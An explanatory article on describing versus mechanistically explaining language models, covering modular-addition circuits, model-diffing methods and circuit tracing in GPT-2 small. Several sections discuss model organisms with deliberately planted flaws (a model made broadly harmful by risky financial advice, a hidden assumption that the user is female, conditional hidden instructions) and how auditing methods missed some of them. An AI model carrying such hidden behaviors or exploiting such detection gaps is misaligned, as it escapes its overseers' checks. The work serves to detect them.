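# Describing what a model does versus explaining how it computes it

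## What describing and explaining a language model mean

People who study large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, give two broad kinds of account of them. In a behavior-level description, they state what a model outputs, for example that it replies in French when the user writes in French, or that it agrees with whatever opinion the user voices first. In a mechanistic account, they identify parts inside the model and explain what each part computes and how the parts together produce the output. Claims about what some internal state of the model represents fall between the two. The difference matters in AI safety because people working on it want to know how a model will act in situations nobody has tried.

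A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which uses arithmetic to compute new lists for the next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, and large models have billions or trillions of them. Nobody knows how to choose good weights in advance. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, training starts with random weights, the model predicts the next word of a text trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to the right answer. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

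The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to pick one token at random (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, so many claims about behavior are claims about how often something happens.

Someone with black-box access to a model can send inputs and read outputs, as any user of a chat service can. White-box access adds the weights and activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses "black box" more broadly, for any model whose operations a person cannot understand by inspecting it. By that definition, a model whose weights anyone can download is usually still a black box, because a researcher can read every weight without being able to tell how the model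 will respond to a new prompt.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is part of the model's output, even when it reads like a report of the model's internal computation. The model samples it token by token, as it does the answer, and people can read it without access to the weights. The reasoning affects the answer because the model computes each new token from the text before it. But reading the reasoning cannot show whether the activations did what it describes.

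### A network that adds modulo 113

All of this is easier to see in a model small enough to understand completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models, to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through this training set, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

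"It adds modulo 113" is a complete behavior-level description of the network. Anyone with black-box access can check it by running all 12,769 pairs and counting the mistakes. But the description doesn't specify the method. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, whereas the network uses trigonometry.

It begins by placing each number on several circles. For a number a it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, so that each step from one number to the next turns a hand by k/113 of a full circle. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its middle layers then combine the two inputs according to the identities from school trigonometry:

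cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of the sum on each circle. The "modulo" part comes free, because a hand that passes a full turn is back where it started. Finally the network scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The result reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. One circle would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, since the highest-scoring wrong candidate would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Using several circles widens the margin because different wrong candidates score highest on each circle. With k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong candidate is 8 away from the correct answer (8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn), and with k = 35 it is 42 away. When the network adds the five scores together,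 only the correct answer has the maximum from every circle.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how performance changes. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, the network's loss (the error that training reduces) rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with the simple trigonometric formulas from their account, and accuracy did not change. The formulas explain about 95 percent of the variation in the final scores. The other 5 percent looks like noise, because using the formulas alone gives a lower loss than using the full network.

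### Four kinds of claim

People make four kinds of claim about a model like this one, and each needs its own evidence.

- **What the outputs look like.** Given 100 and 50, the network answers 37. To check, run it.
- **Which change to the input changes the output.** Raise the first number by one and the answer goes up by one (or from 112 back to 0). Swap the two numbers and it stays the same. To check, run a counterfactual experiment: change one thing in the input, run the model again and compare.
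- **What an internal state represents.** The activation for the number 100 encodes its position on the five circles. To check this, one has to look inside.
- **Which internal steps compute the output.** The network combines sines and cosines by the identities above. Looking is not enough here, and one has to intervene on the parts, as Nanda and colleagues did.

A claim about how changing the input changes the output is fully causal, because the experimenter holds everything else fixed, but it does not identify the mechanism. Suppose a program looks up all 12,769 answers in a stored table. Raising the first number by one raises its answer by one, just as it does for a network that computes the answers with trigonometry, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Davies and Khakzar therefore class counterfactual explanations as behavioral, separate from work on what a network represents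 and which operations it runs. Similarly, if a language model's medical advice changes when someone deletes the patient's age from the prompt, the age influenced the advice, but the experiment does not show how.

A claim about how a model represents its inputs also doesn't specify the steps it computes with them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention (the component that moves information between tokens) and one with attention held constant. Both learned to place numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other used a procedure they call the Pizza, which averages the points for the two numbers and finds which slice of the circle their midpoint falls in. This method works poorly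 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint lands at the center, where all the slices meet. The network compensates by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and with three it reached 91.4 percent.

The weakness also shows in the output. The Pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, while the Clock network's mostly doesn't. So someone who saw all the scores, and not just the winning answer, could tell the two networks apart without looking inside either. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the usual contrast between behavior and mechanism is misleading, because careful behavioral tests, especially of odd cases and breakdowns, can rule out mechanisms. That seems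 right, though the pattern in the scores shows only that the two networks differ, and recognizing it as a sign of pizza slices requires the formulas.

### Levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr held that an information-processing device has to be understood at three levels. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. In his example, a cash register adds because the rules we expect a bill to follow (the order of the goods makes no difference, buying nothing costs nothing) define addition. The middle level covers how the device represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to add them, such as Arabic numerals and carrying the one. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each.

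"It adds modulo 113" belongs to the top level, the circles and identities to the middle, and the particular weights and neurons to the bottom. Davies and Khakzar point out that a trained network has no description at the middle level until someone interprets it. Before that, we can say only, trivially, that its representations are its lists of numbers and its algorithm is the arithmetic it performs on them.

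How much detail to include at the middle level is partly a matter of choice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm. They show that in both, each neuron switches on only for a limited group of numbers, roughly those that lie close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer where the groups from different circles overlap. They liken the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their to-do lists differently. Zhong and colleagues aren't wrong to see two algorithms, because whether two networks "work the same way" depends on how much detail counts.

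Philosophers of science largely agree on what a mechanistic explanation must contain, and Williams and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organized so as to produce the phenomenon being explained. A model that only fits the regularities is descriptive, however accurate it is. To explain a system mechanistically, a researcher has to identify internal components and show, through effects on the system's behavior, that they play the causal role claimed for them. Such an explanation supports intervention because it shows which components to change. It need not go down to the smallest parts, since a component at one level can be a mechanism of its own at the next, and on this view no level is uniquely correct. Some philosophers of neuroscience defend causal explanations that name no mechanism, though much of that disagreement is about how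 broadly to use the word "mechanism".

### Block's lookup table

The table of stored sums resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which holds an hour's conversation by looking everything up. Its programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side talks sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each exchange, it repeats the search with the whole conversation so far. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed replies. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

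Block used the machine to defend what he called psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He claimed only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence. Martians could be intelligent, in his view, even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too large. Block roughly estimated that it would need 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target was a claim about the concept of intelligence. A defender of that claim could add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion in size, but that would set a condition on the system's inner workings and so concede Block's point. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argued instead that the machine's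 linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Predicting what a system will output doesn't require settling this dispute. Block designed his machine to respond sensibly to every input in an hour-long conversation. Knowing that it looks up its responses in a table would help someone who cares only about its output if the table had gaps, but not otherwise.

### What a mechanism adds to prediction

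Early in training, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied was in effect a table with gaps. It had memorized the training pairs and got those right, but it got most of the other 8,900 or so wrong. Someone who tested it only on the training pairs would have seen only correct answers and wrongly concluded that it adds modulo 113.

Examining the internals distinguishes the memorizing network from the one that does trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much worse the network did on the training pairs without the five frequencies, and how well it did on all pairs with only those frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, both measures changed steadily while the ordinary loss on training and test pairs stayed flat. The test loss dropped only afterward, so the mechanism was forming long before the network's behavior changed. This result is impressive,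 but it relied on hindsight. They knew which frequencies to track because they had already analyzed the finished network, and they could not predict when the test loss would drop.

A tester could also have caught the memorizing network by running the other 8,900 pairs. If a tester can try every input, knowing the mechanism doesn't help predict outputs, because the test results already include them all. A mechanistic account can therefore help predict outputs only for untested inputs, which for a language model are nearly all of them.

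Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off between how much computation a proof of a model's accuracy takes and how high an accuracy it guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, and takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations. They stopped at four numbers because a fifth would have made this check infeasible. They then used part of the mechanism, in which the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, to prove that accuracy is at least 95.31 percent on average. That took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer. Relying more on the mechanism shortened the proof further but lowered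 the guarantee to about 70 percent, because the explanation did not capture everything in the weights and a proof has to assume the worst about the rest. Testing a few thousand random inputs would give a decent estimate of the accuracy with very little computation, but it would not guarantee that accuracy and could miss a rare failure entirely.

Two networks can give nearly the same outputs and still respond differently when someone alters them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and found the same trigonometric algorithm in circuits of very different sizes. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a task. Under ordinary training, the circuit used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers evened out the training signal that each neuron received,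 it used about 254. The two versions gave nearly the same answers, with 99.8 and 97.6 percent accuracy on unseen pairs. But the spread-out network held up better when the researchers deleted neurons at random, and the concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using its idle neurons. A complete table of the networks' answers would not have revealed either difference. Developers routinely fine-tune language models and sometimes prune them, so understanding the mechanism has a practical use even for someone who already knows every output.

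Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the modular addition work, leads a group at UC Berkeley that has pursued both kinds of account. Its members have traced circuits in language models and developed a method in which one model generates candidate descriptions of how two sets of texts differ and another checks those descriptions.

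## Describing behavior by comparing sets of outputs

The method from Steinhardt's group produces distribution-level descriptions, such as "these replies are more formal than those". Such a description compares collections of texts as wholes, so it can be true even if some individual texts don't fit it. Comparing collections narrows down what to describe, because many things are true of any one model's output (it contains verbs, it is mostly in English) but few of them distinguish it from another model's. The collections can be two models' answers to the same prompts, one model's answers before and after fine-tuning, or one model's transcripts from tests and from ordinary use.

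### A proposer and a verifier

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Ruiqi Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) call the model that generates candidate descriptions the proposer and the model that checks them the verifier. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, read five texts from each collection and completed a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". It did this twice for each of 30 selections of texts, producing 60 candidates. For 20 of the selections, the researchers used texts that a separate classifier could assign to one collection with high confidence, to give the proposer clear examples.

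Ten texts are weak evidence for a claim about thousands, and the proposer sometimes described a quirk of a single text. So the verifier, a question-answering model, tested each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. For each pair, it judged whether the description fit the first text better than the second, for example whether the first was more positive. The system ranked the candidates by the results and returned the best five.

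The ranking estimates a quantity that Zhong and colleagues call classification accuracy:

CA(h) = E[h(x1, x0)]

Here x1 is a random text from group 1 and x0 is a random text from group 0. h(x1, x0) is 1 if people would say the description fits x1 better than x0, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all such pairs. CA is therefore how often someone who knew only the description could tell which text came from which group.

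Suppose one model gives replies of 12, 30 and 45 words, another gives replies of 10, 20 and 40 words, and the description of the first model is "is longer". The 12-word reply is longer than one of the other model's replies, the 30-word reply is longer than two, and the 45-word reply is longer than all three. The description holds for six of the nine pairs, so CA is about 0.67. A perfect description would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

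The verifier only approximates human judgments, and one that tends to answer "yes" would inflate every score. Zhong and colleagues therefore had the verifier answer each question twice, with the texts swapped the second time. If V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", x1 is the text from group 1, and x0 is the other text, the pair's score is ½(V(x1, x0) − V(x0, x1) + 1). The score is 1 if the verifier favors x1 both times, 0 if it favors x0 both times, and ½ if it gives the same answer in both orders.

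They tested the system on 54 classification datasets that already had human-written descriptions. With the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and no verifier, at least one of the top five descriptions was close to a human one for 7 percent of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31 percent, fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61 percent, and a 175-billion-parameter proposer reached 76 percent. Today's models are far stronger, so the figures are of historical interest, but they show that checking candidates helped a great deal even when the proposer was poor.

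The system sometimes described a dataset correctly where people had described it wrongly. Researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "subjective" sentences as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" ones as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues reread the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its creators had collected the sentences from those two sources.

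On a dataset of spam messages, the system reported that the spam contained more hyperlinks. This describes the messages, and a spam filter trained on them might not rely on links. The researchers tested such a filter on ten of their own work messages that contained links. It marked all ten as spam, but marked none as spam after the researchers removed the links. This counterfactual experiment, which the comparison had suggested, showed that the links influenced the filter.

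### Giving the search a goal

Any two large collections differ in many ways, and most of the differences are of no interest to the person asking. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore gave the proposer a statement of what the user wants to know, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ. They also changed the score. T(h, x) is how certain a reader is, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of a single text x, and the validity of h is the difference between the averages for collections A and B:

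V(h) = E[T(h, x) for x in A] − E[T(h, x) for x in B]

If 30 percent of one airline's reviews clearly mention legroom and 10 percent of another's do, the validity of "mentions legroom" is 0.2. The researchers split each collection in half, searched for descriptions in one half and checked them on the other. Without the split, a description could score well just because it fits chance features of the texts used to find it.

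To measure the effect of the goal, they built 300 artificial problems in which the two collections differed in two ways, only one of which was relevant to the goal. For example, if the user had asked about topics, one collection might consist of English texts, mostly about sports, and the other of French texts, mostly about art. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system gave the right answer 27 percent of the time when it had both the goal and a model to check the candidates. Accuracy fell to 15 percent without the goal, 8 percent without the checking and 5 percent without either.

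They then ran a GPT-3 version on 675 real problems, which produced 3,296 descriptions. Human ratings were expensive, so the researchers picked 21 descriptions that seemed likely to pass a statistical test, spent about $1,500 on ratings and kept the 13 that passed. Because of how the 21 were chosen, the pass rate isn't a fair estimate of how many of the 3,296 are true. The model's validity scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ones, but the model's score was higher in all five cases that the paper discusses in detail. For "mentions lack of legroom" in reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary, the model gave 0.38 and the raters 0.16. Selection may explain part of the gap, because the system kept only descriptions that the model had scored well.

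Even a valid description of how two sets of text differ doesn't establish why they differ. For example, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did. Zhong and colleagues point out that family might matter more to the women's happiness, or the women might just mention people of all kinds more often.

### From collections of text to whole models

One type of problem in the 2023 collection was comparing texts written by two language models. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built only for this case. It compares two models' answers to the same prompt, which removes differences that arise only because people asked the models different things. A "vibe" is a scale with two described ends, such as formal to friendly. For each pair of answers, a language model acting as a judge gives 1 if the first model's answer is higher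 on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no difference. The average over all pairs shows how consistently the scale separates the models.

GPT-4o proposed the scales, and two cheaper models scored every pair of answers in both orders. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, the system recorded a 0 from that judge for that pair. The system dropped scales on which the judges agreed little more than chance, and scales that barely separated the models. It then trained a simple classifier to predict from the scores which model wrote which answer. It returned the pairs that the classifier got wrong to GPT-4o to find differences that the existing scales had missed.

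Dunlap and colleagues applied this to real conversations in which users compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. The classifier identified the models correctly 69 percent of the time after one round and 80 percent after three. Llama was funnier, used more bold type and commented less on ethics. The scales predicted which answer users preferred only 61 percent of the time, and a fixed list of ten common traits did about as well. So searching for new scales helped tell the models apart but did little to explain what people liked.

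In earlier work, 200 annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers with people's and listed the differences. VibeCheck found most of these differences but missed that GPT may make up facts and that it sticks to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these misses to the proposer, which was itself a GPT model and so had the same weaknesses. The proposer also had no reference material for checking facts.

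### Frequency and accuracy

By 2026 researchers were calling such comparisons "model diffing", a term that also covers comparisons of models' internals. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only black-box access. Both start from two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots.

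In the first method, which resembles VibeCheck, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. A program groups similar differences into clusters, and Gemini summarizes each cluster in a sentence of the form "model A does X more". The program discards any cluster in which fewer than 65 percent of the differences show the same model doing X more.

The second method adapts one from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers of both models being compared. A sparse autoencoder, trained to split an activation into a few active features that someone can label, is applied to the reader's activations rather than to those of the compared models. The method selects features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and Gemini then labels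 and summarizes them.

Kempf and colleagues tested the resulting descriptions on 500 other prompts. For each prompt, a judge that doesn't know what the description predicts decides which answer shows the behavior more, or that neither does. Call the result J. It is 1 if the judge picks the model that the description names, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. With n = 500, two formulas summarize the results:

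frequency(h) = (number of prompts where J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts where J = 1) / (number of prompts where J ≠ 0)

One test case was a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding flaws. It was a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which tends to make a model harmful on other subjects too. The first method produced the description that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The judge found a difference in harmfulness on 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4 percent) and picked the fine-tuned model all 17 times (an accuracy of 100 percent).

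A judge guessing by coin toss would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 tries. The sample is still small, though, and is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 84 percent. The frequency depends on how many of the prompts gave the model an occasion for harmful advice, and most WildChat prompts aren't requests for advice about money, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model is safe 96.6 percent of the time in general. The frequency also depends on how the behavior is described. The second method described the same tendency more broadly, as counterintuitive or potentially harmful advice, often given with too much confidence. This description applied to 17.2 percent of the prompts, with 96.5 percent accuracy.

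Earlier work used a single score, roughly the share of prompts where the description picks the right model minus the share where it picks the wrong one. This equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 0.034 for the description about harmful advice. A description that applied to every prompt but picked the right model only 51.7 percent of the time would get the same score. On the 2022 scale, where a tie counts as half, both would have a CA of about 0.517, barely better than guessing. Ranking descriptions this way would put the one about harmful advice near the bottom and the one saying that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers near the top. The description about shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6 percent and an accuracy of 94.2 percent.

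That finding was also correct. Kempf and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original's. Only the first method had detected this. The researchers also compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview and found changes that Google had not documented. By direct count, tables appeared in 0.7 percent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 percent of the preview's, and mathematical typesetting appeared in 5.2 percent and 11.1 percent. The first method described the preview as using tables to organize information, while the second described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The descriptions of the Gemini versions were less accurate than those of the model organisms, averaging 63 percent accuracy for the first method and 72 percent for the second.

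### A planted assumption that hardly showed

Another model organism was a copy of Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had fine-tuned to silently assume that the user is female. Neither method found this assumption, and both instead reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These were real effects of the training, but not the one its designers intended.

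Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The fine-tuned model behaved as trained when they asked it questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", but another model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit the assumption. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the original and the fine-tuned model. A judge found that fewer than 7 percent assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two models. If anything, the original model did so slightly more often. The same was true of 513 promising prompts selected from nearly 20,000. Individual prompts could still elicit the assumption. When asked for safety tips for a travel guide to Morocco, the fine-tuned model assumed a woman in 30 percent of its answers, for example by adding advice that began "As a woman".

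The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Two judge models disagreed about which of the two Gemmas made the assumption more often on English prompts.

One remedy is to let the investigator choose the prompts. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, describes a language-model agent that writes its own prompts, compares two models' answers and decides what to try next. It works for up to ten rounds, under instructions to presume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The agent seldom reported differences between two copies of the same model, but when it compared different models, it found differences that hardly anyone would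 have thought to test for. For example, when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's sex and name.

The agent also missed the female-user assumption. Like the two fixed-prompt methods, it found that the fine-tuned Gemma gave shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the problem is the model organism, which has so many side effects that the intended behavior isn't its most noticeable feature. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but a real model's flaw may not be its most noticeable feature either, so the method could miss it too. The agent could have exposed the assumption with one question about wedding clothes, but it had no reason to ask. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly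 have revealed the assumption.

Experiments with planted rules show a related weakness, which is that the agent was generally better at finding what had changed than when the change occurred. The researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as replying in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. The agent found that rule and put the cutoff at about 175 characters. But when the model switched its indentation style in Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal, the agent noticed the indentation and not the animals. When the condition was spelling errors in the prompt, which none of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained, one run missed both the condition and the behavior and reported an unrelated difference.

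### Validating side effects statistically

A system that generates hundreds of descriptions will produce some that look right by luck. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) focused on ruling these out in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. An intervention is any deliberate change to a model, such as fine-tuning it or editing its weights. Their system groups prompts by subject, collects answers from the original and the changed model, and splits the prompts in each group into a construction set and a validation set. It gives one language model about 20 pairs of answers from the construction set, and that model writes one description of the difference. The system then gives another model, the discriminator, that description and a single answer from the validation set, without identifying which model wrote the answer. The discriminator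 scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches what the description predicts for one model rather than the other.

If the description is good, the two models' answers should get different scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, in the direction the description predicts. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The measure is essentially the classification accuracy used in 2022. The Mann–Whitney U test converts the AUC into a p-value, the probability of a separation at least this strong if the description were useless.

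At the usual threshold of 0.05, about seven of 135 useless descriptions would pass by chance, so Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/135, and accepts only the descriptions up to that position. If only one description passes, its p-value has to be below about 0.0004. On average, no more than 5 percent of the accepted descriptions should be false positives.

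In a test with known answers, they instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and looked for it using prompts on other subjects. In all four runs for each of 36 personas, at least one validated description identified the persona. They then examined three real interventions, one of which edited ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B. A standard personality test that scores only the model's "yes" or "no" showed almost no change, but the model's longer answers tended to drift toward the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania.

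Another intervention was meant to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, the system validated no descriptions. On prompts asking the model to complete statements about people and other real-world subjects, it validated about 10 of 50 descriptions, most of which described vaguer or less accurate answers. The effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59, but someone who had used only the personality prompts would have reported that the intervention had no side effects.

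In this work, "validated" means only that the discriminator could use the description to tell the models apart, which is possible even if parts of the description are wrong. Many of the descriptions are long and combine several claims. If a sentence contains both "reasons step by step" and "is more honest", the discriminator may rely only on the first claim, leaving the second untested. In the persona experiment, about a third of the descriptions did not identify the persona, yet nearly all of them passed, with an average AUC of 0.90. Pope and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing individual themes separately.

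A harder test is whether a description lets a reader predict what a model will do. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) tried this with small classifiers for tabular data. They gave a language model the inputs, one classifier's answers and a description of how a second classifier differed, and had it predict the second one's answers. In one comparison on blood-donation data, with the best-performing description writer, the language model was right 83 percent of the time when the classifiers agreed, but only 64 percent of the time in the cases the description was supposed to explain, where they disagreed.

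### When the judge is wrong

All these methods rely on language models as judges, and statistical tests don't remove a judge's bias. If a judge consistently mistakes long answers for careful ones, more samples will make the mistake look more certain. Using several judges helps when their errors differ, but models trained on similar data may share errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of 42 model judges on answers in eight languages, argues that agreement among such judges is not the same as agreement with people. So when two judges agree, as VibeCheck requires, their agreement shows that a scale is clear enough to apply consistently, but not that they applied it as a person would.

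When a description concerns something a program can count, such as tokens, tables or hyperlinks, there is little reason to trust a model's opinion instead. No simple count exists for claims about harmfulness or honesty, so someone has to read a sample of the answers, which Kempf and colleagues recommend for any important finding. They also point out that their measures evaluate only the descriptions a method produces and can't reveal a difference it missed.

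### Differences that don't reach the text

Targeted prompts can reveal differences that ordinary conversation rarely shows. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between two values, and found distinct patterns in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. But this method works only for someone who already suspects that the models' values differ.

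Another approach compares logits, the scores from which a model picks each token, instead of the text it writes. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a model and its fine-tuned version on the same ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and list the tokens that gained most. They then count which tokens appear most often across these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. The score may still be too low for the model to write the word there, so comparing outputs would miss the change. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, without prompts aimed at them.

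The method needs the original model and the full list of scores, which users of a chat service don't see. It returns words, and a person or another model has to guess what behavior they point to. Kempf and colleagues had less success when they examined the tokens on which the two Gemini versions disagreed most, finding mainly differences in formatting. The difference in results may be due more to the models than to the methods, since fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves a clearer mark than a general update. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses token probabilities to find and label kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, such as archaic spelling, which larger models predict better.

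*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes differences between models' internal activations in sentences. This method detected harmful fine-tuning better than a black-box baseline but did not match the best existing comparison methods.

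## Explaining a computation by tracing its parts

Finding that two models' activations differ doesn't explain how either model gets from its prompt to its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, points out that many behaviors depend on parts that interact across layers. A mechanistic account has to cover those interactions.

To explain a computation by tracing its parts, researchers choose a behavior narrow enough to measure, a prompt that produces it, and a contrasting prompt that lacks whatever triggers it. They swap activations between the model's runs on the two prompts to find the parts that affect the behavior, and discard the rest. Then they work out what each remaining part does and test whether the parts together reproduce the behavior.

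### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien, Steinhardt and colleagues (2022) followed these steps in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, on prompts like "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time.

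The contrasting prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names. For example, Mary and John might be working at the store when Alice gives a drink to someone. No name repeats, so the sentence doesn't indicate who gets the drink. The researchers ran the model on the original and contrasting prompts and stored the activations. Then, in a step called patching, they ran the model on the original prompt again but replaced one part's output with its output from the contrasting prompt. If the logit difference falls, the part was supplying information that the answer depends on.

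They patched attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far (it "attends" to those with high weights) and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's activation separately.

A head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do, and ordinary patching measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. To measure how head A directly affects head B, they gave A its output from the contrasting prompt, held all heads except A and B at their original values, and recorded B's output. Then they ran the original prompt again, replacing only B's output with the recorded one. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits, looked for the heads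 that affect those, and continued back toward the input.

They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. Roughly in the order in which they act, these are:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Pass on the same position by attending to the token after the first "John" |
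| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to |
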